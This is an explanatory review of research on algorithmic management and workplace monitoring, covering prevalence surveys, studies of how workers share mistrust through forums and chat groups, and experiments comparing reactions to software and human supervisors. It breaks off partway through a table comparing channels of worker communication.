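# How workers' mistrust of algorithmic management spreads: peer support, shared norms and resistance to monitoring

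## What algorithmic management is and why workers' responses to it are social

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do a manager's work: assigning tasks, monitoring, rating, paying and disciplining workers. *Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term to describe how the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft ran a large workforce of drivers with very few human supervisors. Its definition covers "software algorithms that assume managerial functions" and the institutional arrangements around the software, such as a company's rules for removing drivers with low scores. The software need not involve artificial intelligence, so a rostering program that fills shifts by fixed rules also counts.

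Monitoring software, or bossware, records workers' activity, location, speech or output for their employer. Some writers also use "bossware" for automated decision systems, as the National Employment Law Project (NELP), a US advocacy group, does in *When Bossware Manages Workers* (2025). Recording and deciding often go together, but a firm can log keystrokes and still leave a human supervisor to interpret them.

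Workers respond to these systems in many ways, including speeding up, quitting and going on strike. A worker's choice can depend on what other workers know about the system and which responses they approve of.

### The five functions in one shift

Ride-hailing work in about 2014, as Lee and colleagues described it, shows how the functions fit together. A driver switched on the app and waited. When a passenger asked for a ride, the software offered the trip to the closest or roughly the closest car, and the driver had about 15 seconds to accept. The screen showed the passenger's name, picture, rating and location. Drivers could not choose among several passengers, and they could decline a trip only by letting the time run out.

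The app tracked the car's position and the driver's acceptance rate, which is the share of offered trips the driver accepted. Every refusal counted the same, including those by women who did not want to pick up men without a profile picture at night.

After each trip the passenger gave the driver up to five stars, and the app averaged the scores over a hundred or more trips. A single bad score therefore had little effect, but several could put a driver's work at risk. If all the other scores in 100 trips are five stars, a single one-star score lowers the average to 4.96, and eight lower it to 4.68. Drivers in the study were proud of a 4.98 and feared for their work below 4.7.

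When passengers outnumbered available cars, fares in that area rose and the map on the driver's phone changed colour. The driver kept the usual 80% of the higher fare, although the increase sometimes disappeared before the driver arrived. Low scores could lead to a review or to immediate deactivation, in which the company closed the driver's account. A driver could work the whole evening without dealing with a human manager.

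### Platform work and monitored employment

Driving of this kind is platform work, meaning paid tasks that workers get through an app or website. Delivery is too, and software developers and teachers also find work through online platforms, as do people who complete microtasks, very small jobs done on a screen. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, surveyed almost 4,000 of these online workers in 15 countries. According to its report *Algorithmic control* (2026), 78% had their time tracked and 53% worked under screenshots or keystroke logging. More than 40% faced automatic warnings for substandard work, and the platform could immediately suspend or close the accounts of between 20% and 27%.

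In warehouses, call centres and remote offices, employers add software to an existing hierarchy. ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes conveyor-belt scanners that checked whether warehouse staff inspected hundreds of items an hour, and a clinic whose managers told a pharmacist to spend less time with patients after tracking her appointments. In both places, people could act on what the software recorded. *Algorithmic Management* (Wood, 2024), a review of the research, concludes that this is the usual arrangement, with the system prompting a human manager who then encourages or disciplines the worker. Ride-hailing is a rare case in which the software can run without a manager stepping in. Wood also points out that most studies cover platforms and warehouses, so offices are understudied relative to their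 share of the workforce.

Employers also record different things in different industries. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a brief from the European Commission's research service, finds cameras, sensors and vehicle tracking mostly in transport, manufacturing and similar industries. Finance and public administration rely more on monitoring computer use, calls and internet activity.

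These differences affect how easily workers can talk to each other. Warehouse staff share a building, while drivers are scattered across a city and may never meet unless they wait in the same car park or join the same online forum. Remote office workers can reach each other in seconds, but often through accounts that belong to their employer. Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* reports that 12% of EU workers say their employer monitors their calls or emails. Among the online platform workers in Eurofound's data, 67% reported that their communications were monitored.

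### How common it is

Estimates of how common algorithmic management is vary widely, depending on what is asked and who answers. The highest come from employers. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six of them and first published the results in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). Its later brief, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, puts adoption at 90% of firms in the United States, an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. A firm counts as an adopter if it has any one of 15 kinds of tool, from shift allocation to fatigue detection, even if the tool only collects data. The OECD attributes the high totals to this breadth. Harsher uses are much less common, with 14% of managers across the six countries reporting software that sanctions poor performance.

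In 2024 and 2025, the Joint Research Centre surveyed over 70,000 people across the EU. Software automatically allocated schedules for 24% of them and tasks for 21%, according to Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*. Monitoring was more widespread, as 37% said a digital system recorded their working hours, though only 14% worked under cameras. Monitoring was also more common than automated scheduling or task assignment in a July 2024 survey of 1,273 US workers. Equitable Growth's *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (2024) reports some form of electronic monitoring for 68%, automated scheduling for 34% and automated task assignment for 32%.

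The employer and worker figures are compatible, because a firm counts as an adopter even if it uses only one rostering program in a single department, while workers report only on their own jobs. Equitable Growth acknowledges that workers can also be wrong. Some may not know about monitoring, since employers often don't have to disclose what they use, and others assume monitoring that doesn't exist. Workers' reports may still be the better guide to how they respond, because people react to the monitoring they believe is happening. In US organisations with 1,000 or more workers, 88% reported monitoring, against 43% in those with fewer than ten. Monitoring is therefore most common where workers have many colleagues to discuss it with, which suggests that peers are likely to matter there.

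More recent accounts show the range of monitoring but give no better totals. A coalition of research and labour organisations published *Bossware Comes to California* in October 2026, drawing on the experience of 25 workers in fields that included healthcare, warehousing, software engineering and cleaning. *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026) reports that the coalition concluded bossware is widespread across industries, especially tools that collect biometric data such as facial features or voice characteristics. Twenty-five accounts can show that employers in very different fields use such tools, but not how many do. Other reporting from 2026 shows monitoring extending to workers' manners. According to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*, Burger King announced a chatbot in workers' headsets that tracks whether cashiers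 say please and thank you.

### Why one worker's response depends on others

Mistrust here means a worker's expectation that the system, or those who run it, will judge or treat them unfairly. Monitoring does not make every worker mistrustful. When Equitable Growth asked US workers what the technology in their workplace was for, 42% agreed that it protected health and safety and 36% that it helped workers improve, while 31% thought their organisation used it to discipline workers and 18% to discourage talk about workplace problems. The employer's explanation also matters, because workers who understand the monitoring tend to feel more fairly treated, according to a 2022 meta-analysis described in Scientific American.

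Workers who mistrust the software that manages them have trouble checking their suspicions alone. One driver interviewed by Lee and colleagues received a request from more than ten minutes away, although the app showed three other cars close to the passenger. The driver decided the system had made a mistake and turned the trip down. It may have, but the software also weighed factors other than distance, and the app didn't show why it had chosen this driver. Each driver sees only their own offers, so several drivers who compare offers from the same hour have a better chance of telling an error from a rule. Researchers use the term collective sense-making for comparing experiences in a group to work out how an opaque system behaves. Asking a manager may not help, since 27% of managers who used these tools said in the OECD survey that they had trouble following the logic of the software's decisions.

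Workers also can't easily find out where their data go. Researchers from three US universities signed up as an employer, installed nine monitoring apps and then logged in as a worker. All nine apps passed names, emails or other identifying details to outside companies, and a third could track a worker's precise location outside working hours, as Fortune's *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (2026) reports.

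A worker's measured performance can also depend on colleagues. *It's Always a Losing Game* (Sum, Shi and Fox, 2024) opens with a Reddit user's complaint that employers compare each worker's productivity with the average of the others, so everyone's extra effort raises the standard for all. In Eurofound's survey, between 64% and 70% of online platform workers were subject to leaderboards, which display workers' relative standing. When workers are compared like this, how much one loses by slowing down depends on whether the others slow down too.

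A worker who refuses alone has little leverage because the employer can usually do without one person. A driver who declines a poorly paid trip loses the fare and a little of their acceptance rate, and another driver can take the passenger. Lannie Duong, the pharmacist in the Associated Press story, objected to having her minutes counted and hoped that colleagues would speak up too, but they largely did not. By then she had begun volunteering with other pharmacists to organise a union. She says that her employment ended after medical leave.

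Resistance is any act by which workers, alone or together, evade, slow, contest or refuse a system's control. Duong's complaint was resistance, and so is a workaround that a worker keeps private. Whether such acts stay private depends partly on the worker's peer network, the informal ties through which workers exchange information and support outside the employer's channels. It also depends on norms, which are shared expectations about what group members do and approve of, often backed by praise or disapproval. Lee and colleagues found a small example of peers influencing a refusal. Drivers posted warnings on forums about passengers who had behaved badly, and other drivers then rejected those passengers even though each rejection lowered their own acceptance rate.

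### From mistrust to joint action

In theory, these pieces form a sequence. A worker comes to mistrust the system and makes contact with others in the same position. Contact brings peer support, which may be information, sympathy or practical help. As members compare experiences, they build up shared knowledge of what the software measures and pays, which they can use to devise tactics. A tactic that enough people use and approve of becomes a norm. Belonging to such a group may in time change how members see their work, for example whether they think of themselves as running a small business or as working for the app as their boss. The last step is joint action, including coordinated refusal, in which many workers withhold labour from an app at once, or decline the same kinds of jobs, to change what it pays.

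Whether each step leads to the next is an empirical question, and the study that named algorithmic management gives reasons for caution. All the drivers in the study described online forums as a main source of knowledge and companionship, which supports the first steps. But the most useful advice on the forums was about raising one's ratings, which meant doing better on the company's terms. When drivers asked why the software had assigned a particular trip, they mostly got sympathy and jokes, because nobody in the forum knew the answer.

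Contact can also come before mistrust, as when a newcomer with no complaint learns mistrust from a colleague's story. People who join a drivers' forum or a union chat may have been angrier than their colleagues from the start. If members of such groups resist more than other workers, researchers cannot tell from that difference alone whether the group changed its members or attracted workers who were already more resistant. To separate the two, researchers need to follow the same workers over time, or find settings where something other than the workers' own attitudes determined who met whom.

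## One study that follows mistrust from a single worker to a group

*It's Always a Losing Game*, by Cella Sum, Caroline Shi and Sarah Fox of Carnegie Mellon University, examines how workers in a range of industries understand and respond to monitoring. Two of the workers describe how other people's views changed what they did. One of them also tried to change her colleagues' habits, so her case shows most of the steps by which mistrust spreads from one worker to a group.

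### Nine forums and ten interviews

The researchers collected posts from nine work-related forums on Reddit, written from 2019 to 2022, when the pandemic moved many office jobs into people's homes. Filtering left 9,362 posts, of which the researchers judged 783 (about 8%) relevant. They read 200 of these closely and labelled the themes in each. They also interviewed ten workers between November 2023 and January 2024.

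The interviews matter because a forum post rarely shows what happened next. The largest source of posts was r/antiwork, a forum about exploitation and labour rights. Medlar, Liu and Głowacka (2022), in *Nobody Wants to Work Anymore*, analysed its activity from January 2019 to July 2022 and found that 75% of the people who posted there did so only once. Someone who asks for advice and never posts again leaves no record of whether they took it. An interviewer can ask what the worker did, but has to rely on the worker's memory.

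The choice of forums also affects the results. Two politically minded forums supplied 481 of the 783 relevant posts (61%), but only 78 of the 200 that the researchers coded (39%). A relevant post from one of the other seven forums was about two and a half times as likely to be coded as one from these two, which reduced the political tilt but did not remove it. *Mental health concerns prelude the Great Resignation* (2022), another study of Reddit users, describes r/antiwork as "strongly political" and uses the forum r/jobs instead, partly because its members are less politically skewed. Workers do use the tactics they describe on r/antiwork, but how often a tactic appears there is a poor guide to how common it is elsewhere.

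### P5: advice from colleagues and from strangers

One interviewee, P5, worked remotely as a marketing coordinator in Mexico for an employer that used a tracker. Her colleagues on WhatsApp told her to accept it, while strangers on Reddit told her that her employer was mistreating her. She then urged her colleagues to take breaks without feeling guilty.

The two peer networks influenced P5 in opposite ways. Members of the WhatsApp group shared an employer and could talk outside the company's software, which gave them much of what a group might need to resist, yet they advised compliance. They may have been cautious because they had jobs to lose, or they may have known something about the employer that made the tracker seem tolerable. The strangers on Reddit risked nothing by calling it mistreatment, and they had heard only P5's side. Neither group was necessarily the better judge. But P5 learned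 from Reddit that people elsewhere thought what her team put up with was wrong, an opinion her colleagues had not offered.

P5 asked her colleagues only to stop feeling guilty about resting, not to deceive the tracker or refuse to use it. Guilt about breaks depends partly on norms, because people feel it when they think others disapprove or are working harder. It can also have a practical basis, since a person who takes breaks stands out in the data only if the rest of the team works straight through. P5 therefore had a reason to persuade her colleagues as well as to change her own habits.

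The case shows a worker bringing an idea from an outside group into her own workplace, but the researchers do not report whether her colleagues changed what they did.

P5's account also leaves open how much Reddit changed her mind. She may have disagreed with her colleagues from the start, since a worker who was satisfied with their answer would have had less reason to listen to strangers. In that case, Reddit gave her the confidence to say what she already thought. Or she may have half accepted the tracker until other people described it as mistreatment. The difference matters because if forums mainly embolden people who already object, they will do little in a workplace where nobody does.

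### P9: a reader who decided to do less

Another interviewee, P9, read r/antiwork and decided to work below capacity, which is known as output restriction. Unlike P5, who had taken what she heard back to her team, P9 could act without anyone else's cooperation. Reading a forum can be enough to influence someone, so a forum might affect more people than post on it.

Readers of r/antiwork can also get a distorted idea of what other workers think. About 1.3 million people commented on the forum during the period that Medlar and colleagues studied, but the most active 1% of them wrote almost 30% of the comments. This small group can make holding back effort look more widely accepted than it is, which could affect norms if they depend partly on what people believe others approve of.

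P9's case is weaker evidence of influence than P5's. People who choose to read an anti-work forum may already be inclined to do less, and the forum may only have given P9 a justification. Nobody measured P9's output before and after, so the only evidence of a change is P9's own account of deciding to do less. An employer would see somewhat lower figures at most, and P9's colleagues might notice nothing. Effort held back in private cannot become a group norm until others find out about it.

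### What workers did, and what they told each other to do

Across the posts and interviews, the researchers found several kinds of response:

- commiseration, in which workers share complaints and sympathy
- research, in which they look for information about the monitoring
- obfuscation, in which they hide or distort what the software records
- slowing down
- quitting.

These responses depend on other people to different degrees. Commiseration requires at least one other person. A worker can do research alone, though it goes faster when others share what they have found. Workers can also obfuscate, slow down or quit alone, even when the idea came from someone else. Most of these responses leave the monitoring in place. Obfuscation, for instance, makes the record less accurate, but the employer still collects it and may still use it to make decisions.

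Workers most often advised quitting. They also often recommended formal collective action, such as organising a union, but seldom practised it. The setting probably explains part of this gap, because members of a Reddit forum mostly work for different employers and so cannot organise a workplace together. A worker can quit alone, but one who wants to unionise has to persuade colleagues first, and they may answer as P5's did.

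*The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), a later study with Sum and Fox among its authors, describes technology workers who did organise. One became more comfortable supporting a union after seeing many colleagues openly show their support on the company's Slack, a workplace messaging service. Employers can monitor Slack for organising, so workers who show support there take a risk that anonymous Reddit users do not. That risk may help make their support convincing, although a single interview cannot establish this.

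The advice to quit also reflects the job market of its time. US workers quit 4.5 million jobs in November 2021, then a record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2022). Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026) puts the figure for September 2026 at 3.4 million. Vacancies also fell, from a peak of 7.5% of all filled and unfilled jobs in March 2022 to 4.6% in October 2026, according to Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026). A worker who quits now has fewer openings to choose from, and forum members may have become slower to advise it.

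Newcomers drawn by publicity are unlikely to be the main reason that advice to quit was so common on r/antiwork. In October 2021, after news outlets began covering viral posts about people leaving their jobs, the forum gained more than 330,000 subscribers in two weeks, and long-standing members complained that the newcomers had changed it. But Medlar and colleagues compared the subjects under discussion before and after this growth and found no major shift.

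Quitting also hurts the group, because the colleagues who stay are still under the software and have lost someone who was willing to object. The worker who leaves escapes only that employer's software, and the next employer may well monitor too, since monitoring is so common in US workplaces.

### Who is missing from the sample

Reddit users are not typical workers. In Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025), 26% of US adults said they used the site, including about 40% of those with a college degree and 15% of those with no more than a high school diploma. Users were also disproportionately young, male and Democratic. Reddit probably underrepresents warehouse and call-centre staff, who are among the most closely monitored workers and often do jobs that don't require a degree. Workers who find the software harmless, or rarely think about it, also have little reason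 to post.

The interviews have a similar problem, because the recruitment wording tended to attract people critical of monitoring. The ten accounts varied, and one participant, P6, was more positive. But ten volunteers cannot show what share of monitored workers seek out their peers, or what share of those go on to resist.

The study also has no comparison group of similar workers without such contact, so it cannot separate the influence of peers from attitudes that P5 and P9 already held. Its only evidence of change is what interviewees remembered, and people who have come to see monitoring as unjust may recall their earlier doubts as stronger or weaker than they were.

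Despite these limits, the study shows that a worker can begin with a private worry, take it to other people, come away with a different view of what is acceptable and try to pass that view on. One credible case is enough to show that this sequence occurs, and it gives researchers a specific pattern to look for in larger studies. The study cannot show how often the sequence occurs, or whether contact with peers caused the changes that interviewees described.

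The bias in the sample also makes it more persuasive that P5's colleagues encouraged her to comply, because a study that attracts critics of monitoring should tend to find peer groups that encourage resistance. Her colleagues had not volunteered to talk about surveillance and appear in the study only because she mentioned them. Workers who have come to terms with a tracker, and who advise others to do the same, may be much more common than ten interviews with critics would suggest.

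## Why algorithmic monitoring breeds mistrust

Mistrust begins with how an individual worker experiences a system, and two people on the same team can disagree about the same tracker, as P5 and her colleagues did. Psychologists and economists have studied its causes, mostly by monitoring people, or asking them to imagine being monitored, and comparing their reactions. The results vary, with people objecting more to software than to a human watcher in some experiments and preferring the software in others.

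### What workers have reason to mistrust

Workers often don't know what a system records or how it uses that data to make decisions. Vitak and Zimmer note in *Surveillance and the future of work* that monitoring increasingly happens without employees knowing. Workers who know about a system but not its rules have to guess what the rules are. *Pacifying the Algorithm*, an analysis of 12,294 comments from an online community of freelancers, describes freelancers obeying rules they only assume exist, for example by undervaluing their own work or contacting fewer clients. Even a correct guess may soon be out of date because the systems change quickly.

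Software also scores what it can record, which may leave out the reason for what happened. A call-centre worker who spends 20 minutes calming a distressed customer looks slow if the software only counts calls. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) gives the example of a student who feared that exam-monitoring software would mistake ordinary movement for cheating. "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now," she said. Her fear of being misread had reduced her autonomy, the sense of choosing one's own actions.

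A human invigilator might not have understood her much better. People tend to overestimate how well they understand other people's decisions and how well others can read their intentions. Some mistrust of software may therefore reflect too much confidence in human supervisors.

Errors do more damage when the worker can't correct them. Schlund and Zitek imagine a smartwatch that misses a bicycle ride. The wearer can ignore the mistake if they only use the watch to keep fit, but not if their insurance discount depends on the count. A driver who loses an account after a run of unfair ratings is in a similar position.

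Workers may also take monitoring as a sign of what their employer thinks of them. A firm that checks every minute seems to expect idleness, and a conscientious worker may find this insulting.

### Software compared with a human supervisor

Schlund and Zitek ran four experiments to test whether people react worse to monitoring by software than by a person. In Study 1, 107 people each wrote about a time when artificial intelligence had monitored and evaluated them and a time when a person had.

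In Studies 2 and 3, researchers monitored participants during a video call. Participants first listed ideas for a theme park as a group, then each worked alone to list attractions for it. Three minutes into the group task, either a research assistant or an account the researchers had set up, named "AI Technology Feed", told them that they weren't producing enough ideas. In Study 2 the assistant spoke to the group but the supposed AI sent a written message, so Study 3 used written messages for both. In Study 3, the assistant or supposed AI also stayed in the call throughout.

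In Study 4, 814 people imagined selling products by phone while an algorithm or a person analysed a sample of their calls. Half read that the purpose of the analysis was to evaluate their performance, and half read that it was to give them feedback to help them improve.

In the table, autonomy, the wish to resist and the intention to quit are on scales from 1 to 7. The last column gives each difference in standard deviations (*d*); researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. For percentages, it gives φ, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables.

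| Study | Measure | Algorithm | Human | Size of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: recalled experience | Perceived autonomy | 2.81 | 3.32 | *d* = 0.32 |
| | Wish to resist | 3.54 | 2.93 | *d* = 0.31 |
| 2: video call, 157 people | Criticised the monitoring | 30.9% | 6.6% | φ = 0.31 |
| | Ideas produced alone | 6.07 | 8.37 | *d* = 0.52 |
| 3: video call, 117 people | Perceived autonomy | 3.91 | 4.61 | *d* = 0.70 |
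| | Criticised the monitoring | 11.7% | 0% | φ = 0.25 |
| | Ideas produced alone | 6.18 | 7.74 | *d* = 0.43 |
| 4: imagined job, evaluation | Perceived autonomy | 2.49 | 2.85 | *d* = 0.30 |
| | Intention to quit | 5.20 | 4.92 | *d* = 0.18 (marginal) |
| 4: imagined job, development | Perceived autonomy | 3.18 | 3.03 | *d* = 0.13 (not significant) |
| | Intention to quit | 4.34 | 4.55 | *d* = 0.13 (not significant) |

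Only Studies 2 and 3 recorded behaviour. Criticism is the clearer sign of resistance, although it became rarer once the researchers made the two conditions more alike. In Study 3, seven of the 60 people monitored by the supposed AI voiced criticism, compared with none of the 57 monitored by the assistant.

The drop in the number of ideas is harder to interpret. Schlund and Zitek count it as resistance because the stated aim of the monitoring was to get more ideas, but participants may simply have found it harder to concentrate. Loss of autonomy helped explain the criticism in Study 3 but not the lower output. Participants were also in groups when they received the warning, so some may have become annoyed because others were.

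Study 4 measured only what people said they would do. When the purpose of monitoring was evaluation, they felt less autonomy under the algorithm than under a human, and their greater intention to quit was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.072). Both differences disappeared when the purpose was developmental. The purpose mattered more than who or what did the monitoring. Under the algorithm, changing the purpose from evaluation to development lowered the intention to quit by 0.86 points, while replacing the algorithm with a human evaluator lowered it by only 0.28.

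An employer may not get the same result by changing the wording. Participants had no reason to doubt the purpose they read about, but employees may have seen earlier assurances broken. Schlund and Zitek warn of a backlash if a firm presents monitoring as developmental and then uses it to evaluate people.

### When people prefer the software

Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In five experiments with 3,499 participants in total, people accepted tracking by technology more readily than tracking by humans.

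In the first experiment, 117 students who were going to sit a laboratory test later that week chose between an app run entirely by an algorithm and one in which a human analyst worked on the same data. They believed their choice would take effect, and about 79% picked the algorithm. The other four experiments measured reactions to imagined jobs. In one, 215 business students rated two job offers that differed only in whether an algorithm or an analyst handled data from badges that tracked employees' social interactions. On a scale from 1 to 7, their likelihood of accepting averaged 3.54 with the algorithm and 2.66 with the analyst. They expected to worry less about negative judgment and feel more autonomy under the algorithm.

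Raveendhran and Fast attribute the preference to this fear of judgment, since people don't expect an algorithm to think badly of them. But the participants didn't welcome tracking of either kind. When the researchers added a job with no monitoring, 82% of the people who imagined it liked their situation, compared with 47% of those who imagined being tracked by an algorithm and about 41% of those who imagined being tracked by a human.

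The purpose of the tracking can't fully explain why the two sets of experiments had different results. Raveendhran and Fast mostly described tracking that gave people feedback, while most of Schlund and Zitek's participants faced evaluation. When Schlund and Zitek did describe feedback for development, the averages leaned slightly towards the algorithm. However, Raveendhran and Fast also tested the effect of purpose with 1,101 employed adults. Acceptance was lower when the company would use the data for personnel decisions, but even then people preferred the algorithm, by 2.91 to 2.59.

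The two pairs of researchers also meant different things by human monitoring. For Raveendhran and Fast, a device or app collected the data in both conditions, so participants were in effect choosing whether a person would also look at it. In Schlund and Zitek's human condition, an assistant watched people work over a video call, which is closer to ordinary supervision. Someone might object to a person looking at their data and still prefer a human supervisor to a machine.

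People may also trust monitoring less once it has criticised them. The people in the video calls had just received a complaint about their work, and some thought it was wrong. One wrote that the monitoring "wasn't that accurate". Raveendhran and Fast's participants mostly judged systems that had not yet criticised them, and one of the schemes was optional and promised either larger bonuses or better health. People may fear being embarrassed in front of a human and misjudged by a machine, and the fear of misjudgment may grow after a machine has criticised them. Neither team varied all these conditions together, so this is a guess.

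Many employees face both risks at once. Wood's review describes the usual arrangement, in which software keeps the record and a human manager acts on it. A worker can worry both about a score that ignores the circumstances and about how the manager will interpret it.

### Trust and fairness among people who work this way

Most participants in these experiments were reacting to a scenario or a short task. In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers’ compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) instead studied people who work under such systems. They surveyed 435 European crowdworkers, who do paid tasks online, in three waves. Workers who perceived more surveillance had less trust and a weaker sense of fairness, and worried more about privacy. These views in turn influenced whether they intended to comply with the surveillance, alter it or resist it.

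The researchers also asked about decontextualisation, here meaning a worker's belief that the system judges actions without regard to their circumstances. Where workers believed this, surveillance did more harm to trust and fairness but had a weaker effect on privacy concerns, perhaps because a system that collects little information about a worker's situation seems less intrusive. If so, an employer who collects more data to judge workers in context could improve fairness but weaken privacy.

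Repeating the survey makes it less likely that one bad day affected all of someone's answers, but it can't rule out that mistrustful workers are quicker to notice surveillance. The survey also measures what workers intend to do, not what they actually do. *Algorithmic control and gig workers* (2021) applies a similar approach to Uber drivers. It proposes that drivers judge the company's control by its effect on their autonomy, fairness and privacy, and that these judgments could help explain why some leave or don't comply.

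Whether monitoring seems fair or invasive depends on its details. In autumn 2020, Vitak and Zimmer showed 645 US adults who had worked from home invented monitoring schemes that varied in what the employer collected, why, for how long and who could see it. Acceptance depended heavily on these conditions, and women objected more than men to several kinds of data collection. Two colleagues can therefore both understand what a tracker does and still disagree about whether it is acceptable.

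### The hidden cost of control

The economics paper *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006) uses a simple game to study the signal of distrust. One player, the agent, stands for a worker, and the other, the principal, stands for an employer. The agent starts with 120 units and chooses how many, *x*, to transfer to the principal. Each transferred unit is doubled, so the agent ends up with 120 − *x* and the principal with 2*x*. Before the agent chooses, the principal can either leave the choice free or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 units, depending on the version of the game.

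Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum than when the principal left them free, and most of those who gave less said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. A purely selfish agent would instead give nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled. If all agents were like this, a principal would always gain by imposing a minimum.

An invented example shows how this can hurt the principal, who earns twice what agents transfer. Suppose half of all agents are selfish and give as little as they can, while the other half would freely give 30 units but give only the required minimum when controlled. Without control, the average transfer is 15 units and the principal earns 30. A minimum of 5 makes every transfer 5 and cuts the principal's earnings to 10. The principal earns 20 with a minimum of 10, and 40 with a minimum of 20. Weak control is therefore worse for the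 principal than no control, but strict control is better. Kosfeld and Falk likewise found that the principal's payoff did not simply rise or fall as control increased.

In a workplace, this would mean that an employer who monitors workers lightly could lose some goodwill and get little extra effort. The comparison is limited because a minimum transfer restricts what the agent can do without anyone watching more closely, so it resembles an activity target more than a camera. The players were also strangers in a laboratory, with no job to lose.

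The game measures behaviour, since transfers affected what players earned, but the size of the effect is in doubt. A later study with a similar title, *Hidden Costs of Control* (2010), repeated the low and medium levels of control three times with 364 people in all. Its results largely conflicted with the original study's, and the hidden costs it found were mostly small. Other experimenters have reproduced a drop in effort under control, so the reaction is probably real but less dependable than the first study suggested.

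### Rule-breaking and performance

Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) report in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* that monitoring can increase the misconduct employers often introduce it to prevent. Across two studies, monitored employees were more likely to cheat on a test, steal equipment or work slowly on purpose. The researchers' explanation is that people who feel that someone else controls their conduct feel less responsible for it. Unlike the resentment in the economists' game, this requires no wish to punish the employer. The researchers also found that fair treatment weakened the effect, so monitoring may do the most harm among workers who already mistrust their employer.

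Across the wider research, monitoring is only weakly linked to rule-breaking. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, pooled results from 70 samples in a meta-analysis. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.09 with counterproductive behaviour (such as wasting the firm's resources or holding back effort), −0.10 with job satisfaction and 0.11 with stress. A correlation of 0.10 means that monitoring accounts for about 1% of the differences between people. The evidence on counterproductive behaviour was the thinnest, with only 11 samples, all based on reports by workers or their colleagues.

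Workplaces differ widely around these averages. Monitoring would have no negative effect on job satisfaction in roughly a quarter of settings, based on the spread that Siegel and colleagues estimate and assuming a bell-shaped distribution. The correlation between monitoring and satisfaction was much more negative where workers had performance targets (−0.25) than where they did not (−0.08). Where the system gave workers feedback, monitoring had a correlation of −0.31 with satisfaction and 0.27 with stress.

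The result on feedback seems to contradict Schlund and Zitek, whose participants reacted better when the purpose was feedback. But a system that gives feedback may also be used to grade people. Siegel and colleagues also had too few studies to test the effect of a developmental purpose on satisfaction or stress. A worker who gets hourly messages about falling behind probably doesn't regard this feedback as help.

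The meta-analysis found almost no correlation between monitoring and performance (−0.01). Most of the studies assessed performance by measured output, such as speed or accuracy. There is some evidence that monitoring helps in particular jobs. *The Invisible Eye?*, which reports two field studies, found that more frequent performance assessments went with better call quality. A separate study, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, by Ravid, White and colleagues, found no increase in performance when monitoring had no explicit purpose. Workers had more positive attitudes where organisations monitored more transparently and less invasively.

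Half the studies that Siegel and colleagues pooled date from 2009 or earlier, before software assigned trips or closed accounts. Most of the pooled studies also compare monitored people with unmonitored people, so they can't show whether algorithmic management provokes more mistrust than the older kind. The small average effects are still evidence against the idea that monitoring alone turns most workers into opponents. Targets, evaluation and secrecy are more likely to do so, and they are common in the systems that manage platform workers.

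### Why a mistrustful worker asks other workers

A worker who receives an unexplained warning and expects unfair treatment has reason to doubt the employer's explanation, and may also worry that asking for one will look like a complaint. Colleagues have less reason than the employer to defend the system, and some may have had the same warning.

Comparing notes can help workers tell a mistake from a rule, as with the drivers' trip offers. It also helps them judge fairness, because they need to know what shifts others get to tell whether the software gives them worse ones. A worker who feels distrusted may also want to know whether the employer watches everyone this closely.

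Asking around can reduce mistrust as well as confirm it, for instance when a colleague knows the harmless reason for a warning. None of these experiments let participants seek out other people to ask, so the evidence that workers do so comes mainly from their own accounts. In *It's Always a Losing Game*, for example, workers who faced a lack of transparency turned to one another.

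## How workers find each other and what support they get

Delivery and ride-hailing apps usually connect each worker only to the company and its customers, so workers who want to compare notes meet elsewhere, mostly on the street, in private chats and on public forums. Where they meet affects how much they trust each other and what they are willing to share.

### From the street to the chat group

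Bonini, Treré and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative affordances*, describe how food couriers in Italy, Spain, Mexico, China and India get to know each other. They interviewed 68 couriers in 2020 and 2021 and spent a year observing dozens of private groups on WhatsApp, Telegram, WeChat and similar services. Couriers often met while waiting for orders outside restaurants, where they asked each other's names and usual areas and swapped phone numbers. Someone then invited the newcomer to a chat group. Adriano, a courier in Messina, Sicily, found the job isolating at first because "it's you, the bike and the backpack", but he gradually made friends.

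Couriers who had joined one group tended to join others. Each city had dozens of groups for the couriers of a particular platform, and courier associations and trade unions ran national ones. Over time, couriers also set up groups of five to ten people for colleagues they had come to trust.

People who do microtasks at home have no shared workplace, but some still meet in person. Gray, Ali and colleagues (2016), in *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network*, interviewed 118 online workers in India. Most used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where clients called requesters post small paid jobs, or a similar platform owned by Microsoft. Akbar, 19, talked about tasks with friends for a few minutes when they met at their mosque, and they continued by video chat at home. Kali, a former engineer, visited her old office every week to discuss search techniques with former colleagues, none of whom had joined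 her on the platform. When the researchers asked her what the platform's designers should improve, she replied, "open an office so that I can meet my co-workers!"

These channels differ in how many people they reach and how much a worker risks by speaking openly.

| Channel | Reach | Anonymity | Trust | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting place | Whoever is there | None | Grows as people meet again | None |
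| Small private chat | About 5 to 10 people | None among members | High, because members choose each other | Members can search it |
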